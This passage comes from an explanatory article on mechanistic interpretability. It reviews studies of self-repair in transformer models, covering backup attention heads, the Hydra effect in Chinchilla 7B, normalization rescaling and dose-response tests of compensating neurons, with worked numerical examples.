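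But a much simpler method, which picks the heads with the largest individual effects in the intact model, did better in three of the eight. A method can also score well on this test by picking any important heads, including ones that mattered just as much before the first removal. The test is therefore weak evidence that these models have backups.

### Removing heads together

Ablating heads one at a time can badly understate what a group of heads does. Wang and colleagues describe a case much like the toy duplicates, in which two identical circuits run in parallel and researchers have to remove both to see what they do.

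Gong and colleagues measured this on the indirect-object task. The losses are in the logit difference, which started at 2.57:

| Heads ablated | Sum of the losses when ablated one at a time | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks dispensable while the other is intact. Removing both caused a loss nearly twice the sum of the losses from removing each alone, whereas for random heads the joint loss was about equal to the sum.

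Even with all eleven heads removed, about half of the original logit difference remains. There may be other routes to the answer, or the heads that were suppressing "Mary" may have weakened their suppression again, or both. One could keep removing heads, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The circuit's 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets.

Wang and colleagues sampled some of these subsets and compared the damage to the circuit with the damage to the full model. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave similar results in both. But when they searched for subsets that would expose a difference, they found some where the results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was still missing something that the model could use.

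Disabling components together can also have less effect than the sum of disabling each one alone. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer that processes gene activity instead of text. Disabling three related internal features together had 0.59 times the summed effect of disabling each separately. For pairs, the figure was 0.74.

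Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but the pattern is the opposite of the one in the indirect-object circuit. If the features could replace one another, disabling one should have little effect and disabling all of them should have a large one. A ratio below 1 would be expected if the features worked like links in a chain, where breaking any link does most of the damage. It could also mean that the features overlap in what they affect, or that the effect has a ceiling. The ratio isn't evidence of backups that take over when something fails.

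### A search that found almost no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup circuit and found almost no evidence of one. Their task uses pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing or an event. They measured the difference in average logit between about 450 nouns for people and a similar number of inanimate nouns, in GPT-2 small and three newer models of three to four billion parameters.

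Their circuits consist of connections between components rather than whole heads. They scored each connection by estimating how much the result would change if the connection carried the signal from the other sentence in the pair. They kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reproduced at least 85% of the difference between the two sentences. This took 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7–13% in the other models.

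Next, they deleted the whole circuit and ran the search again on what was left. The best replacement reproduced less than 0.05% of the difference in each of the four models. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best replacements reproduced 1.6% to 5.6%. The models were already at 1.4% to 5.6% after that deletion, so the new search recovered almost nothing.

This is a real null result, but the test differs from knocking out name movers. Name movers are at the end of a chain, so disabling them leaves the information that "Mary" is the answer available upstream, and later heads can still retrieve it. In the animacy circuits, one of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, where information about the verb enters. Cutting that connection may leave later layers with no information about the verb to retrieve.

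The indirect-object task has a similar bottleneck. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed well without any single MLP layer except the first. A closer comparison would be to remove only the late parts of the animacy circuit and check whether other components take over their function.

Punzo and colleagues add that their search could have missed a backup spread over very many connections. They do rule out a compact backup circuit, at least under their method. Both studies included GPT-2 small, so whether a backup turns up depends on the task and on where the experimenter cuts the circuit, not just on the model.

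### The limits of a single task

Heads that seem interchangeable on one task may do different things elsewhere. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and more likely to produce parts that look redundant on a narrow range of text. In every indirect-object prompt, the right answer already appears in the sentence, so almost any head that copies names can help. Some "backup" heads may have other functions that overlap with this one. Head 10.7 shows the risk of judging a head by one task, because it seemed to specialize in giving wrong names until McDougall and colleagues examined it on ordinary text.

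The details differ somewhat in other models, too. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly influence the answer attend to neither name. In a Stanford-trained model the size of GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues found a head that suppressed the right name less after they ablated the name movers, much as 10.7 does, but in clean runs it attended equally to the right name and the repeated one.

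Testing on near-identical prompts also provides little evidence of how reliable self-repair is. An average loss of 5% on 15 templates could reflect a robust mechanism, or one that happens to work when the answer is a name a few words back. Rushing and Nanda found that, on ordinary text, the amount of self-repair for a single head varies widely from one token to the next.

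## Disabling whole attention layers in Chinchilla 7B

The indirect-object circuit handles one task in a small model. In July 2023, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar compensation in the 32-layer Chinchilla 7B on factual-recall prompts. They ablated whole layers rather than individual heads, and named the compensation the Hydra effect.

*The Hydra Effect* began as an attempt to automate ablation experiments, not to study self-repair. A program would remove components one at a time to find out which ones matter. This required a measure of importance, and two natural measures disagreed.

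### Ablations that cost too little

The experiment measured a layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token and the total effect of ablating the layer at the last token position. Ablation should lower the logit by at least as much as the direct effect.

For most prompts and layers, ablating the layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. The two measures were only weakly correlated, except in the late layers, where few downstream layers remain to respond. Less surprisingly, the early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them lowered the logit a lot, presumably because much of the later computation builds on them.

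To find out why ablations had so little effect, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect in a clean run, ablated one layer, and recorded them all again. Because an ablation can't change anything earlier in the forward pass, any difference had to come from the ablated layer or something after it.

### Layer 18 and layer 20

The main example is attention layer 18, which has a large direct effect in the clean run. Replacing its output with its output from another prompt brought that effect to about zero on average across 15 prompts. Results varied so widely between prompts that a single replacement would have been unreliable.

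With layer 18 ablated, attention layer 20 raised the logit by much more than it had in the clean run. Many of the later MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit, now lowered it less. The direct effects of the other attention layers barely changed. Some invented numbers show how these changes add up:

| Layers | Direct effect, clean run | Direct effect, layer 18 ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
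| Attention layer 18 | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Attention layer 20 | 0.5 | 1.3 | +0.8 |
| Late MLP layers | −1.5 | −0.9 | +0.6 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Logit | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 |

Here the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0. Only layer 20's extra 0.8 is the Hydra effect in the strict sense. The 0.6 from the MLP layers is anti-erasure. These layers had been cancelling part of layer 18's output, so they had less to cancel once layer 18 was disabled. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the effect's name fits the myth only loosely, since the logit still falls on average and sometimes only one head grows in importance.

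Normalization can't explain layer 20's response, because it would have rescaled the other attention layers' contributions too, and those barely changed. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues suggested as an explanation for self-repair in the indirect-object circuit, can't be the general explanation either, because DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without it. It's therefore unclear why a model would use parameters to compensate for damage that doesn't occur in normal use, though McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components.

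Layer 20 was also the layer that grew in their other example. They call the evidence from these examples largely anecdotal, so they then ablated each attention and MLP layer individually on all 1,209 prompts.

### The compensatory effect

For each ablation, McGrath and colleagues calculated the compensatory effect, which is the sum of the changes in the direct effects of all later attention and MLP layers. When the ablated layer is an attention layer, the sum includes the MLP layer with the same number, which runs after it. In the invented example, the compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, or 70% of the 2.0 that layer 18 contributed before the ablation.

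For each layer, they then fitted a straight line across the prompts to see how well the layer's direct effect predicted the compensatory effect. The fit was good only at intermediate layers. It was best at attention layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensatory effect (a correlation of about 0.96).

The 92% figure measures how predictable the compensation is, not how much of the loss the model recovered. The slope of the line measures the amount recovered. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the direct effect would explain all of the variance, but the slope would be 0.1. In Chinchilla 7B, the slope was below one at every attention layer past layer 13, so compensation was incomplete. McGrath and colleagues estimate that it restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where it was strongest.

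The source of the compensation changed with the depth of the ablated layer. After ablations of early layers, later attention layers made up much more of the response. By layer 22 the MLP response was considerably more predictive, and at layer 23 almost the whole response came from MLP layers erasing less. Part of this shift may occur because a layer can only compensate for ablations of earlier layers. If layer 20 often compensates, for example, it can do so for layer 18 but not for layer 23.

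McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% at layer 23 to the Hydra effect, but their own breakdown suggests that very little of it comes from a later attention layer taking over. The most predictable compensation in the model is therefore mostly the release of a cancellation, the kind least like repair. We couldn't tell this from the slope alone, because the toy cancellation and backup networks both restored 0.7 of a lost contribution of 1.

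The good fit also doesn't show that later layers respond in proportion to a signal, because each point on the line comes from a different prompt. Many layers may contribute more on prompts where the model is more confident, which could make the direct effect and the compensation rise together. A direct test would vary the strength of one layer's signal while keeping the prompt fixed.

Alternatively, later layers may respond to the size of the disturbance, regardless of what information it removes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests this in a hybrid vision model, using replacements that disturb the model as much as an ablation does but are unrelated to what the disabled block computed. Compensation in that model depended on the block's content rather than on the size of the disturbance. McGrath and colleagues report no such control for Chinchilla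 7B, although the specific response of layer 20 makes a general reaction to damage seem unlikely.

### The prompts and the top token

These results all come from one model and one set of prompts, and the prompts are probably easy. McGrath and colleagues call the set Counterfact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset of that name to test methods for changing the facts a model has stored. But the full dataset has 21,919 records, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), far more than the 1,209 prompts in McGrath and colleagues' set.

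Meng and colleagues also released a smaller file of known facts, in which Ahmad and colleagues counted 1,209 records. McGrath and colleagues most likely used this file. To collect known facts, Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, continue prompts about facts, and kept the facts for which the model produced the right answer before any other capitalized word.

If these are the same prompts, they cover facts that a much smaller model could already recall. A model may well have more ways to retrieve a famous athlete's sport than an obscure one's, in which case 70% would overstate how much it recovers on facts in general. The figure could also differ for text that doesn't involve recalling facts.

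The measurements also cover only the logit of the top-ranked token. Suppose an ablation lowers the logit of "baseball" by 0.6. Baseball's lead over "football" grows if the ablation lowers the logit of "football" by 1.0, but the model may change its answer if that logit rises by 1.0. Subtracting the average logit doesn't show how any particular competing token changed, so the results can't establish whether the model returns to a target such as keeping the right answer in first place.

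The same restriction leaves it unclear whether late MLP layers that lower the top token are correcting overconfidence in that token or lowering many plausible tokens together. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether this erasure would look like a recalibration of the whole prediction if they considered more tokens.

### Opposition in ordinary runs

Erasure occurs even without ablation, since the late MLP layers have negative direct effects in the clean run. Later work suggests that such opposition is common. Across 18 models, *Through the Looking Glass* finds that contributions against the predicted token total a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. The paper attributes most of this opposition to carrying information between layers and keeping it organized, so a negative direct effect is weak evidence that a layer exists to suppress the answer. The stronger evidence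 in Chinchilla 7B is that the MLP layers' opposition shrank when the attention layer's signal disappeared.

Layers can also oppose each other without regard to any particular token. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. In five of seven families of open models, the similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 over roughly 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. Layers further apart mostly added unrelated or mildly similar vectors.

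The erasure that Patrawala and colleagues found is probably different from what McGrath and colleagues saw. It appeared mainly in the first two-thirds of each model, whereas the erasing MLP layers in Chinchilla 7B come late. Patrawala and colleagues also found none in GPT-2, even though GPT-2 small contains the negative name movers. Both results still make it risky to assume that what one layer writes will survive to the output.

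### Where layer 20 could find the answer

As with the name movers, the ablation probably leaves the information the answer depends on available upstream, because it changes the layer's output only at the last position. In the Wagner prompt, it overwrites the layer's output at "of" but leaves everything the model has stored at "Wagner" intact.

Meng and colleagues added noise to the embedding of the subject's name, which cut GPT-2 XL's average probability for the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored activations from the run without noise to see which ones brought the answer back. The most effective were those of middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name and later attention layers at the last position. The researchers concluded that the MLP layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention then copies the relevant information to where the model makes its prediction.

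The copying seems to involve several layers. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the output of a single attention layer usually had a negligible effect, but restoring the outputs of ten consecutive attention layers at the last position, centred on layer 32 of 48, raised the probability to 16.5% on average. Chinchilla 7B is a different model, and restoring a signal isn't the same as removing one. But if Chinchilla 7B works similarly, disabling layer 18 blocks one of several routes from "Wagner" to "of", and layer 20 can still use another.

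This makes the Hydra effect look a lot like redundancy, but having several available routes to the output doesn't explain why layer 20 contributes *more* once layer 18 is ablated. Something that layer 18 writes must normally reduce layer 20's contribution, either directly or through the layers between them. McGrath and colleagues didn't identify it, and they list what these heads respond to as an open question.

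### Missing features or a missing logit

It is also unclear how much of layer 18's work layer 20 takes over. Besides raising the score for "baseball", layer 18 may write features, or information for later layers to use, such as that the answer is a sport or that Wagner was American. Layer 20 might replace those features, or it might restore only the score for "baseball".

McGrath and colleagues raise this question because the other attention layers changed so little after the ablation. Those layers may never have used layer 18's features, or layer 20 may have supplied substitutes. They say that distinguishing the two would take more detailed experiments with several ablations at once. For example, if layer 20 supplied the missing features, ablating layers 18 and 20 together should change the layers after 20 much more than ablating either one alone.

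The observation that other layers changed little refers only to their direct effects on one token. A layer's output could change a great deal in directions that don't affect the logit of "baseball". Those changes may still matter, because the model reads from this position again when it predicts later words. It could recover the right next token and still lose information it would have used later.

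Whole layers are also a coarse unit of study. Layer 20's growth could come from one head or many, and different heads might respond on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing an entire layer was too drastic, and that ablating single heads would show a cleaner relationship between a component's direct effect and the loss from removing it.

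## Disabling single heads on ordinary text

The relationship was no cleaner for single heads. Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, with roughly 100 million to seven billion parameters. They used text from the Pile, a large mixed collection that includes web pages, books and code, rather than prompts written for one task. Self-repair appeared in all three families on this text, so it isn't limited to prompts about names or famous athletes.

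### Common, incomplete and erratic

Rushing and Nanda ran a million tokens from the Pile, Pythia-1B's training data, through the model and recorded each head's direct effect on the logit of the token that came next. They then resample-ablated each head, using other text from the Pile, and recorded how much that logit changed. For many heads, the average drop in the logit was smaller than the head's average direct effect.

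A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens is a poor measure of its main function. For each head, Rushing and Nanda kept only the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. On these tokens, the rest of the model made up for part of the lost effect of many heads in the later layers, but usually not all of it.

Self-repair may appear concentrated in later layers partly because it is measured by direct effect. Early heads mostly work through later ones, so they have little direct effect to restore. Ahmad and colleagues similarly argue that earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers because direct effects become less reliable further from the output.

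The averages also don't show how much repair varies between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads looked repaired on average, but the amount of repair varied greatly and sometimes exceeded the head's whole direct effect. In those cases, disabling a head that had been supporting the correct token raised that token's logit.

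For the other two heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the change in the logit. One of these heads had large direct effects, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may restore them almost completely. This inference is reasonable if the trend is really flat, because compensation must then grow one-for-one with the direct effect. But a moderate slope could also produce a weak correlation if the points are widely scattered.

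They conclude that no simple rule, such as "the model restores 70% of every late head's direct effect", fits the data. McGrath and colleagues' 70% estimate for the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B was an average over one set of factual prompts, so the share restored on any particular token may well differ.

### Repair by normalization

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some self-repair. This is surprising because Pythia models run the attention and MLP layers with the same number in parallel on the same input, so no head or neuron comes after the last attention layer. Only the final normalization could compensate for disabling a head there.

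The effect follows from the formula for the logit, with z as the final residual stream and w as the right token's unembedding vector. Write S for the normalization factor σ in the clean run and S′ for its value after the ablation. As before, the clean logit is

logit = (w · z) / S

Suppose the ablation changes the head's output by Δh and no other component responds. The new logit is

new logit = w · (z + Δh) / S′ = (S / S′) · (logit + ΔDE)

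where ΔDE = (w · Δh) / S is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the clean factor. Subtracting the clean logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S / S′ − 1) · logit + (S / S′) · ΔDE

The first term is the rescaling of the logit that was already there, and the second is the rescaled loss of the head. Subtracting ΔDE leaves the self-repair:

self-repair = (S / S′ − 1) · (logit + ΔDE)

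For example, suppose the clean logit is 12, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and S / S′ = 1.02. With S frozen, disabling the head would lower the logit to 11.5. Rescaling raises it to 1.02 × 11.5 = 11.73, so the total drop is only 0.27. The 2% change in scale restores 0.23, nearly half of the head's contribution, because it applies to the whole logit and not just the head's part.

This requires S to be larger than S′, so ablation must usually shorten the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda attribute this to components often writing in similar directions, especially on tokens where the head strongly supports the right answer and other components probably do too. Removing a vector that points along the stream shortens it, and the replacement vector, which comes from unrelated text, is unlikely to lengthen it by as much.

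Some invented lengths show how this depends on the replacement. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 20, and the head's output has length 2 and points slightly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.2. The squared length of the whole stream is then 20² + 2² + 2 × 20 × 2 × 0.2 = 420. If the replacement is at right angles to the rest of the stream, the squared length is 400 plus the square of the replacement's own length. The last column of the table gives Rushing and Nanda's measurements for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest:

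| Ablation | Length of the replacement (invented) | S / S′ (invented case) | Tokens with S / S′ above 1 (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 2 | 1.020 | 90.66% |
| Mean | 1 | 1.023 | 98.75% |
| Zero | 0 | 1.025 | 100% |

The order is the same in both columns, which suggests that the length of the replacement is at least part of the reason. An average of many vectors tends to be shorter than the individual vectors because they partly cancel each other out.

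Rescaling can also overcorrect. If the head's direct effect in the example is only 0.2 and zero ablation gives a ratio of 1.025, the logit rises from 12 to 1.025 × 11.8 ≈ 12.1. Rushing and Nanda saw this in another last-layer head of Pythia-160M, where zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head's direct effect on it had been positive.

### A higher logit with almost the same lead

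Normalization multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, so it restores much less than these figures suggest. Suppose the right answer is "baseball", its closest rival is "football", and the ablated head supported only "baseball":

| | "baseball" | "football" | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 12.00 | 11.00 | 1.00 |
| Head ablated, S frozen | 11.50 | 11.00 | 0.50 |
| Head ablated, S free to change | 11.73 | 11.22 | 0.51 |

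Rescaling restores 46% of the drop in the "baseball" logit but only 2% of the drop in its lead. Subtracting the average logit doesn't reveal this, because it removes a constant added to every logit but not a factor that multiplies them all.

The effect is larger for tokens whose logits are further apart. Rushing and Nanda point out that a ratio of 1.02 widens a gap of 10 logits by 0.2, which is a substantial fraction of many heads' direct effects. But rescaling alone can't restore the right answer to first place, because it always favours whichever token is already ahead. If the ablation has put "football" first, rescaling makes the model more confident in that wrong answer.

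Normalization therefore can't explain the repair in the indirect-object circuit, where researchers measure the gap between two names. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, which would have eliminated nearly the whole gap if nothing else had changed. The final normalization would have had to multiply the remainder by more than 40 to produce the gap they observed.

They also tested normalization directly by ablating the name movers while keeping every normalization factor at its clean value. The known backup heads kept 81% of their growth in importance. The average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, so the backups stood out more clearly. Rescaling had added to the apparent importance of many heads, but it didn't account for most of the backups' growth.

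### How much of the repair is rescaling

To estimate how much repair on ordinary text comes from normalization, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the remaining repair to normalization. This remaining repair averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect across many layers.

They describe this figure as directional, meaning it shows that the effect is real but does not measure it precisely. The ratio can be enormous on tokens where the direct effect is close to zero, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. They therefore used only the top 2% of tokens for each head and counted values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%.

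This clipping can inflate the average. If rescaling restores 50% of the direct effect on one token and deepens the loss by 50% on another, the true average is zero, but the clipped average is 25%. The 30% could also arise in different ways: rescaling might restore about 30% on every token, or it might restore everything on three tokens in ten and nothing on the rest. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the second possibility may be partly right.

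The paper also calls the 30% a share of self-repair, but the calculation gives a share of the head's direct effect. If the model restores 60% of a head's direct effect in total and normalization restores 30%, normalization accounts for half of the repair.

Baroni and colleagues provide a check on the size of the effect, although they weren't studying self-repair. For zero ablation, the gap they measured between frozen and recomputed direct effects equals self-repair as defined by the formula above. This gap averaged 49% in GPT-2 Small, which shows how strongly the final normalization responds when a head is removed.

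The figure isn't directly comparable with Rushing and Nanda's 30% because it covers all tokens instead of the top 2%. It also ignores the sign of the gap, so it includes cases in which rescaling deepens the loss. Still, both results suggest that the effect of normalization is too large to dismiss as a technicality.

The gap vanishes in Baroni and colleagues' copy without LayerNorm because S and S′ are equal there. They replaced the factor in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average value, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. Fine-tuning alone doesn't remove the gap, since a copy they fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place had a gap of 58%. They removed LayerNorm this way from all four sizes of GPT-2, and the predictions became only slightly worse.

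These models would be good for testing the remaining mechanisms, because any self-repair in them must come from later heads and MLP layers, but Baroni and colleagues didn't run that test. Later work has generally examined particular mechanisms instead of repeating Rushing and Nanda's survey, so it's unclear how the survey's averages would change in newer models. How much normalization contributes probably depends heavily on the task and the measure. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to it in a true-or-false task.

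### Attention can compensate in the same passive way

Like normalization, the softmax in attention heads is a fixed operation that can hide a loss. It turns scores for earlier positions into weights that sum to 1, so lowering one weight raises the others. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this effect attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

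In their example, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If an experimenter removes the first position's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if the experimenter removes both scores, which moves all the weight to the third position and gives an output of 0.

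Methods that estimate importance from gradients have the same blind spot. If sⱼ is the weight on position j and gⱼ is how much the final logit would rise per unit of that weight, then

effect of a small change in score j = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

When all the positions with large weights carry the same information, the differences in the brackets are zero and so is the estimated effect, even if the output depends heavily on those positions together. Edin and colleagues found this pattern in every model they tested.

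This is redundancy of the plainest kind. Like the toy duplicates, it would often get a self-repair score of zero.

### Neurons that erase less

Later MLP layers respond actively to the loss of a head. McGrath and colleagues had found whole MLP layers that cancelled less after an ablation, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. Their main example is a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. On each of the 2% of tokens where that layer compensated most for the head's removal, they identified the neuron whose contribution rose the most.

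On most of these tokens, the neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the clean run and lowered it less with the head ablated, the same pattern as in the toy cancellation network. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised the logit, so a layer can raise an answer's logit overall while some of its neurons lower it.

A few neurons produce the largest responses. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The combined effect of only a few top neurons often matched most of the last layer's total repair.

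Matching the total this way can be misleading, though. Suppose five neurons add 0.1 each while hundreds of others together take away 0.3. The net repair is 0.2, and any two of the five appear to explain all of it. Rushing and Nanda suspect that something like this happens on a large scale. They estimate that about 60% of the layer's neurons barely change, while the other 40% change by small amounts that are significant together but mostly cancel out.

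Choosing the neurons that rise most also introduces a selection effect. Among thousands of neurons, the biggest rise will be striking even if most of the changes have nothing to do with repair. The choice also favours neurons that started low, so the selected ones are more likely to look like erasers. Choosing neurons on one set of tokens and measuring them on another could address this.

The neurons that compensate most change from prompt to prompt. For the same Pythia-160M head, Rushing and Nanda listed the top ten for each of the most-repaired tokens, and no neuron was on more than 16% of the lists. This counts against a small set of neurons dedicated to repairing that head. But the layer has 3,072 neurons, so one chosen at random would be on only about 0.3% of the lists, and some neurons evidently respond far more often than others. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link with suppression neurons,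 which lower the probability of particular groups of related tokens and would therefore respond only when the model is predicting a token from their group.

Erasure probably doesn't explain all of the self-repair in larger models either. In GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, the neurons that compensated most tended to have negative direct effects in the clean run. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron did. The others near the top typically didn't push against the answer in the clean run, so their response looks more like added support than weaker erasure.

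### Heads that respond to their own output

Rushing and Nanda call a head self-repressing if it contributes less when the residual stream already contains what it would write. To test for this, they recorded a head's output, added it to the stream that the head reads, and ran the model again. In GPT-2 Medium, this reduced the direct effect of head 21.1, and adding three or five times the output reduced it further, roughly in proportion. Other heads are self-reinforcing and contribute more after the same treatment, while some show a mixture of the two.

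A self-repressing head could act as a backup. It contributes less when an earlier head has already written something similar, so ablating the earlier head makes it contribute more. Rushing and Nanda treat this as evidence for the iterative inference hypothesis, the idea that each layer refines the model's current prediction.

The experiment doesn't show that this happens, because it feeds a head its own output rather than another head's. Part of the drop may also come from another effect of normalization. Adding a large vector to the stream increases the factor that divides the head's input, which weakens everything else the head reads. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the drop this effect explains. The effect can't be the only influence on these heads, since it wouldn't obviously make self-reinforcing heads contribute more.

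Rushing and Nanda remark that previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, and induction heads don't appear to be repaired. They suggest that the model needs the work of these heads on every prompt, so there may be no benefit in having other heads help only when that work hasn't already been done.

This remark was anecdotal, and their method isn't well suited to testing it. Previous-token heads mainly supply information to later heads, so they may have little direct effect to restore. Gong and colleagues also removed four sets of heads from GPT-2 small, one of which was the induction heads. The weak correlation they found between growth and repair is some evidence that induction heads have some backup, but it doesn't show that the backup is substantial.

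### States the model never meets

Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but became more cautious when some of it turned out to be a side effect of dividing by the length of the stream. They also worry more broadly that ablation can put a model into internal states that no input would produce. Training never rewarded sensible responses to those states, so the model's response to ablation may reveal little about how it normally works. More cases of self-repair could prove uninteresting once researchers understand them.

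Resampling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it still mixes signals from unrelated texts. Zero ablation usually changes the length of the residual stream vector most, and Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding it or freezing the normalization factors. They also suggest path patching, which replaces a component's signal only along chosen routes through the model. No choice of replacement is safest for every head. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, all three ablation methods changed the normalization factor by similar amounts for one head, but zero ablation changed it much more than the other two for another head.

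The best evidence against the objection comes from runs without ablation. The erasing neurons already suppress the correct token in clean runs. Rushing and Nanda also observed the "backup" name movers copying names on ordinary text with the primary heads intact. These neurons and heads therefore have functions that ablation didn't create, though ablation may still exaggerate how much their behaviour changes.

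Rushing and Nanda think incomplete repair is a manageable problem for researchers who only want to know which heads belong to a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so losing a third of a head's measured effect seldom changes whether they count it as part of the circuit. This is reassuring for ordinary text, but less so for narrow tasks like the indirect-object task, where disabling all three name movers hardly changed the result.

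## Turning a component's signal up and down by degrees

The experiments so far compare a component at its normal strength with the same component disabled. That gives two points for each later part, and two points can't show what happens in between. Suppose a later head adds nothing to the logit in the clean run and 0.7 once an experimenter ablates an earlier head. As the earlier head's signal weakens, the later one could behave in at least two ways:

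| Strength of the earlier signal | Later head switches on | Later head responds in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.175 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.7 | 0.525 |
| 0% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The switch would be a real emergency mechanism, inactive until the earlier signal has almost disappeared. The proportional head's response would be part of its normal function, because signal strength varies from one text to the next and the head would respond to that variation in clean runs too. Distinguishing the two requires testing intermediate signal strengths, as three recent papers do.

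### One scale from true to false

Ahmad and colleagues had four models of seven to nine billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. The models were versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral that their developers had trained to follow instructions. The statements came from the file of known facts that McGrath and colleagues probably used. Each true statement had a false partner with another answer of the same type, as if "baseball" became "football" in the Wagner sentence. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

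Ahmad and colleagues measure the verdict margin, which is the average logit of words for the right verdict (such as "True" and "true") minus the average for the wrong one. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, account for much of this margin. Replacing the core neurons' values with those from the partner statement removed between 53% and 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict.

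To vary the core's signal by degrees, they define a dose, λ. If a is a core neuron's value on the statement, a′ its value on the partner, and m the midpoint between the two, then a dose of λ sets the neuron to

value = m + λ(a − a′) / 2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value. A dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, so it signals the opposite verdict. A dose of 0 puts it midway between those two values, where it carries no information about which statement the model is reading.

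Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On the true statement, its value at dose λ is 2 + λ, so zero ablation is a dose of −2, well past neutral and even past a full swap. On the false statement, its value is 2 − λ, so zero ablation is a dose of +2 and *strengthens* the signal for "false". If the two values were 2.2 and 1.8 instead, zero ablation on the true statement would be a dose of −10. Mean ablation gives a dose close to neutral on average when the reference prompts are balanced, but in the experiment it reached doses as large as 5.1 on individual pairs.

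### Measuring one part while another is disturbed

Ahmad and colleagues call the parts that might respond to the core "directions". A direction can be a neuron, a single output channel of an attention head, or a combination of channels they extract from a weight matrix. Each writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt.

The weights alone were used to choose 97 directions that strongly raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". Of these, 81 come after a core neuron and can therefore respond to it.

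Measuring what a direction contributes at a given dose takes two interventions, one nested inside the other:

1. Run the statement with the core at dose λ and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its core at dose λ on the partner's own scale, and record the direction's value.
3. Run the original statement again with the core still at dose λ, but overwrite the direction with the value from step 2.

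The direction's contribution, E(λ), is the margin in step 1 minus the margin in step 3. For example, if overwriting the direction raises the margin from 2.0 to 2.3, its contribution is −0.3, so it was opposing the right verdict. The damage from dosing the core affects both margins, so it cancels out.

Everything after the direction can respond in step 3, so E is a total effect. This avoids the bias towards late layers in studies that use direct effects to look for compensation.

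### The response is close to a straight line

Ahmad and colleagues propose that, for doses between −1 and 1,

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution at the neutral dose. The core has the same value on both statements at that dose, so this contribution must depend on information that reached the direction by another route. The slope γ is the change in contribution per unit of dose. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it supports the right verdict less as the core supports it more. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

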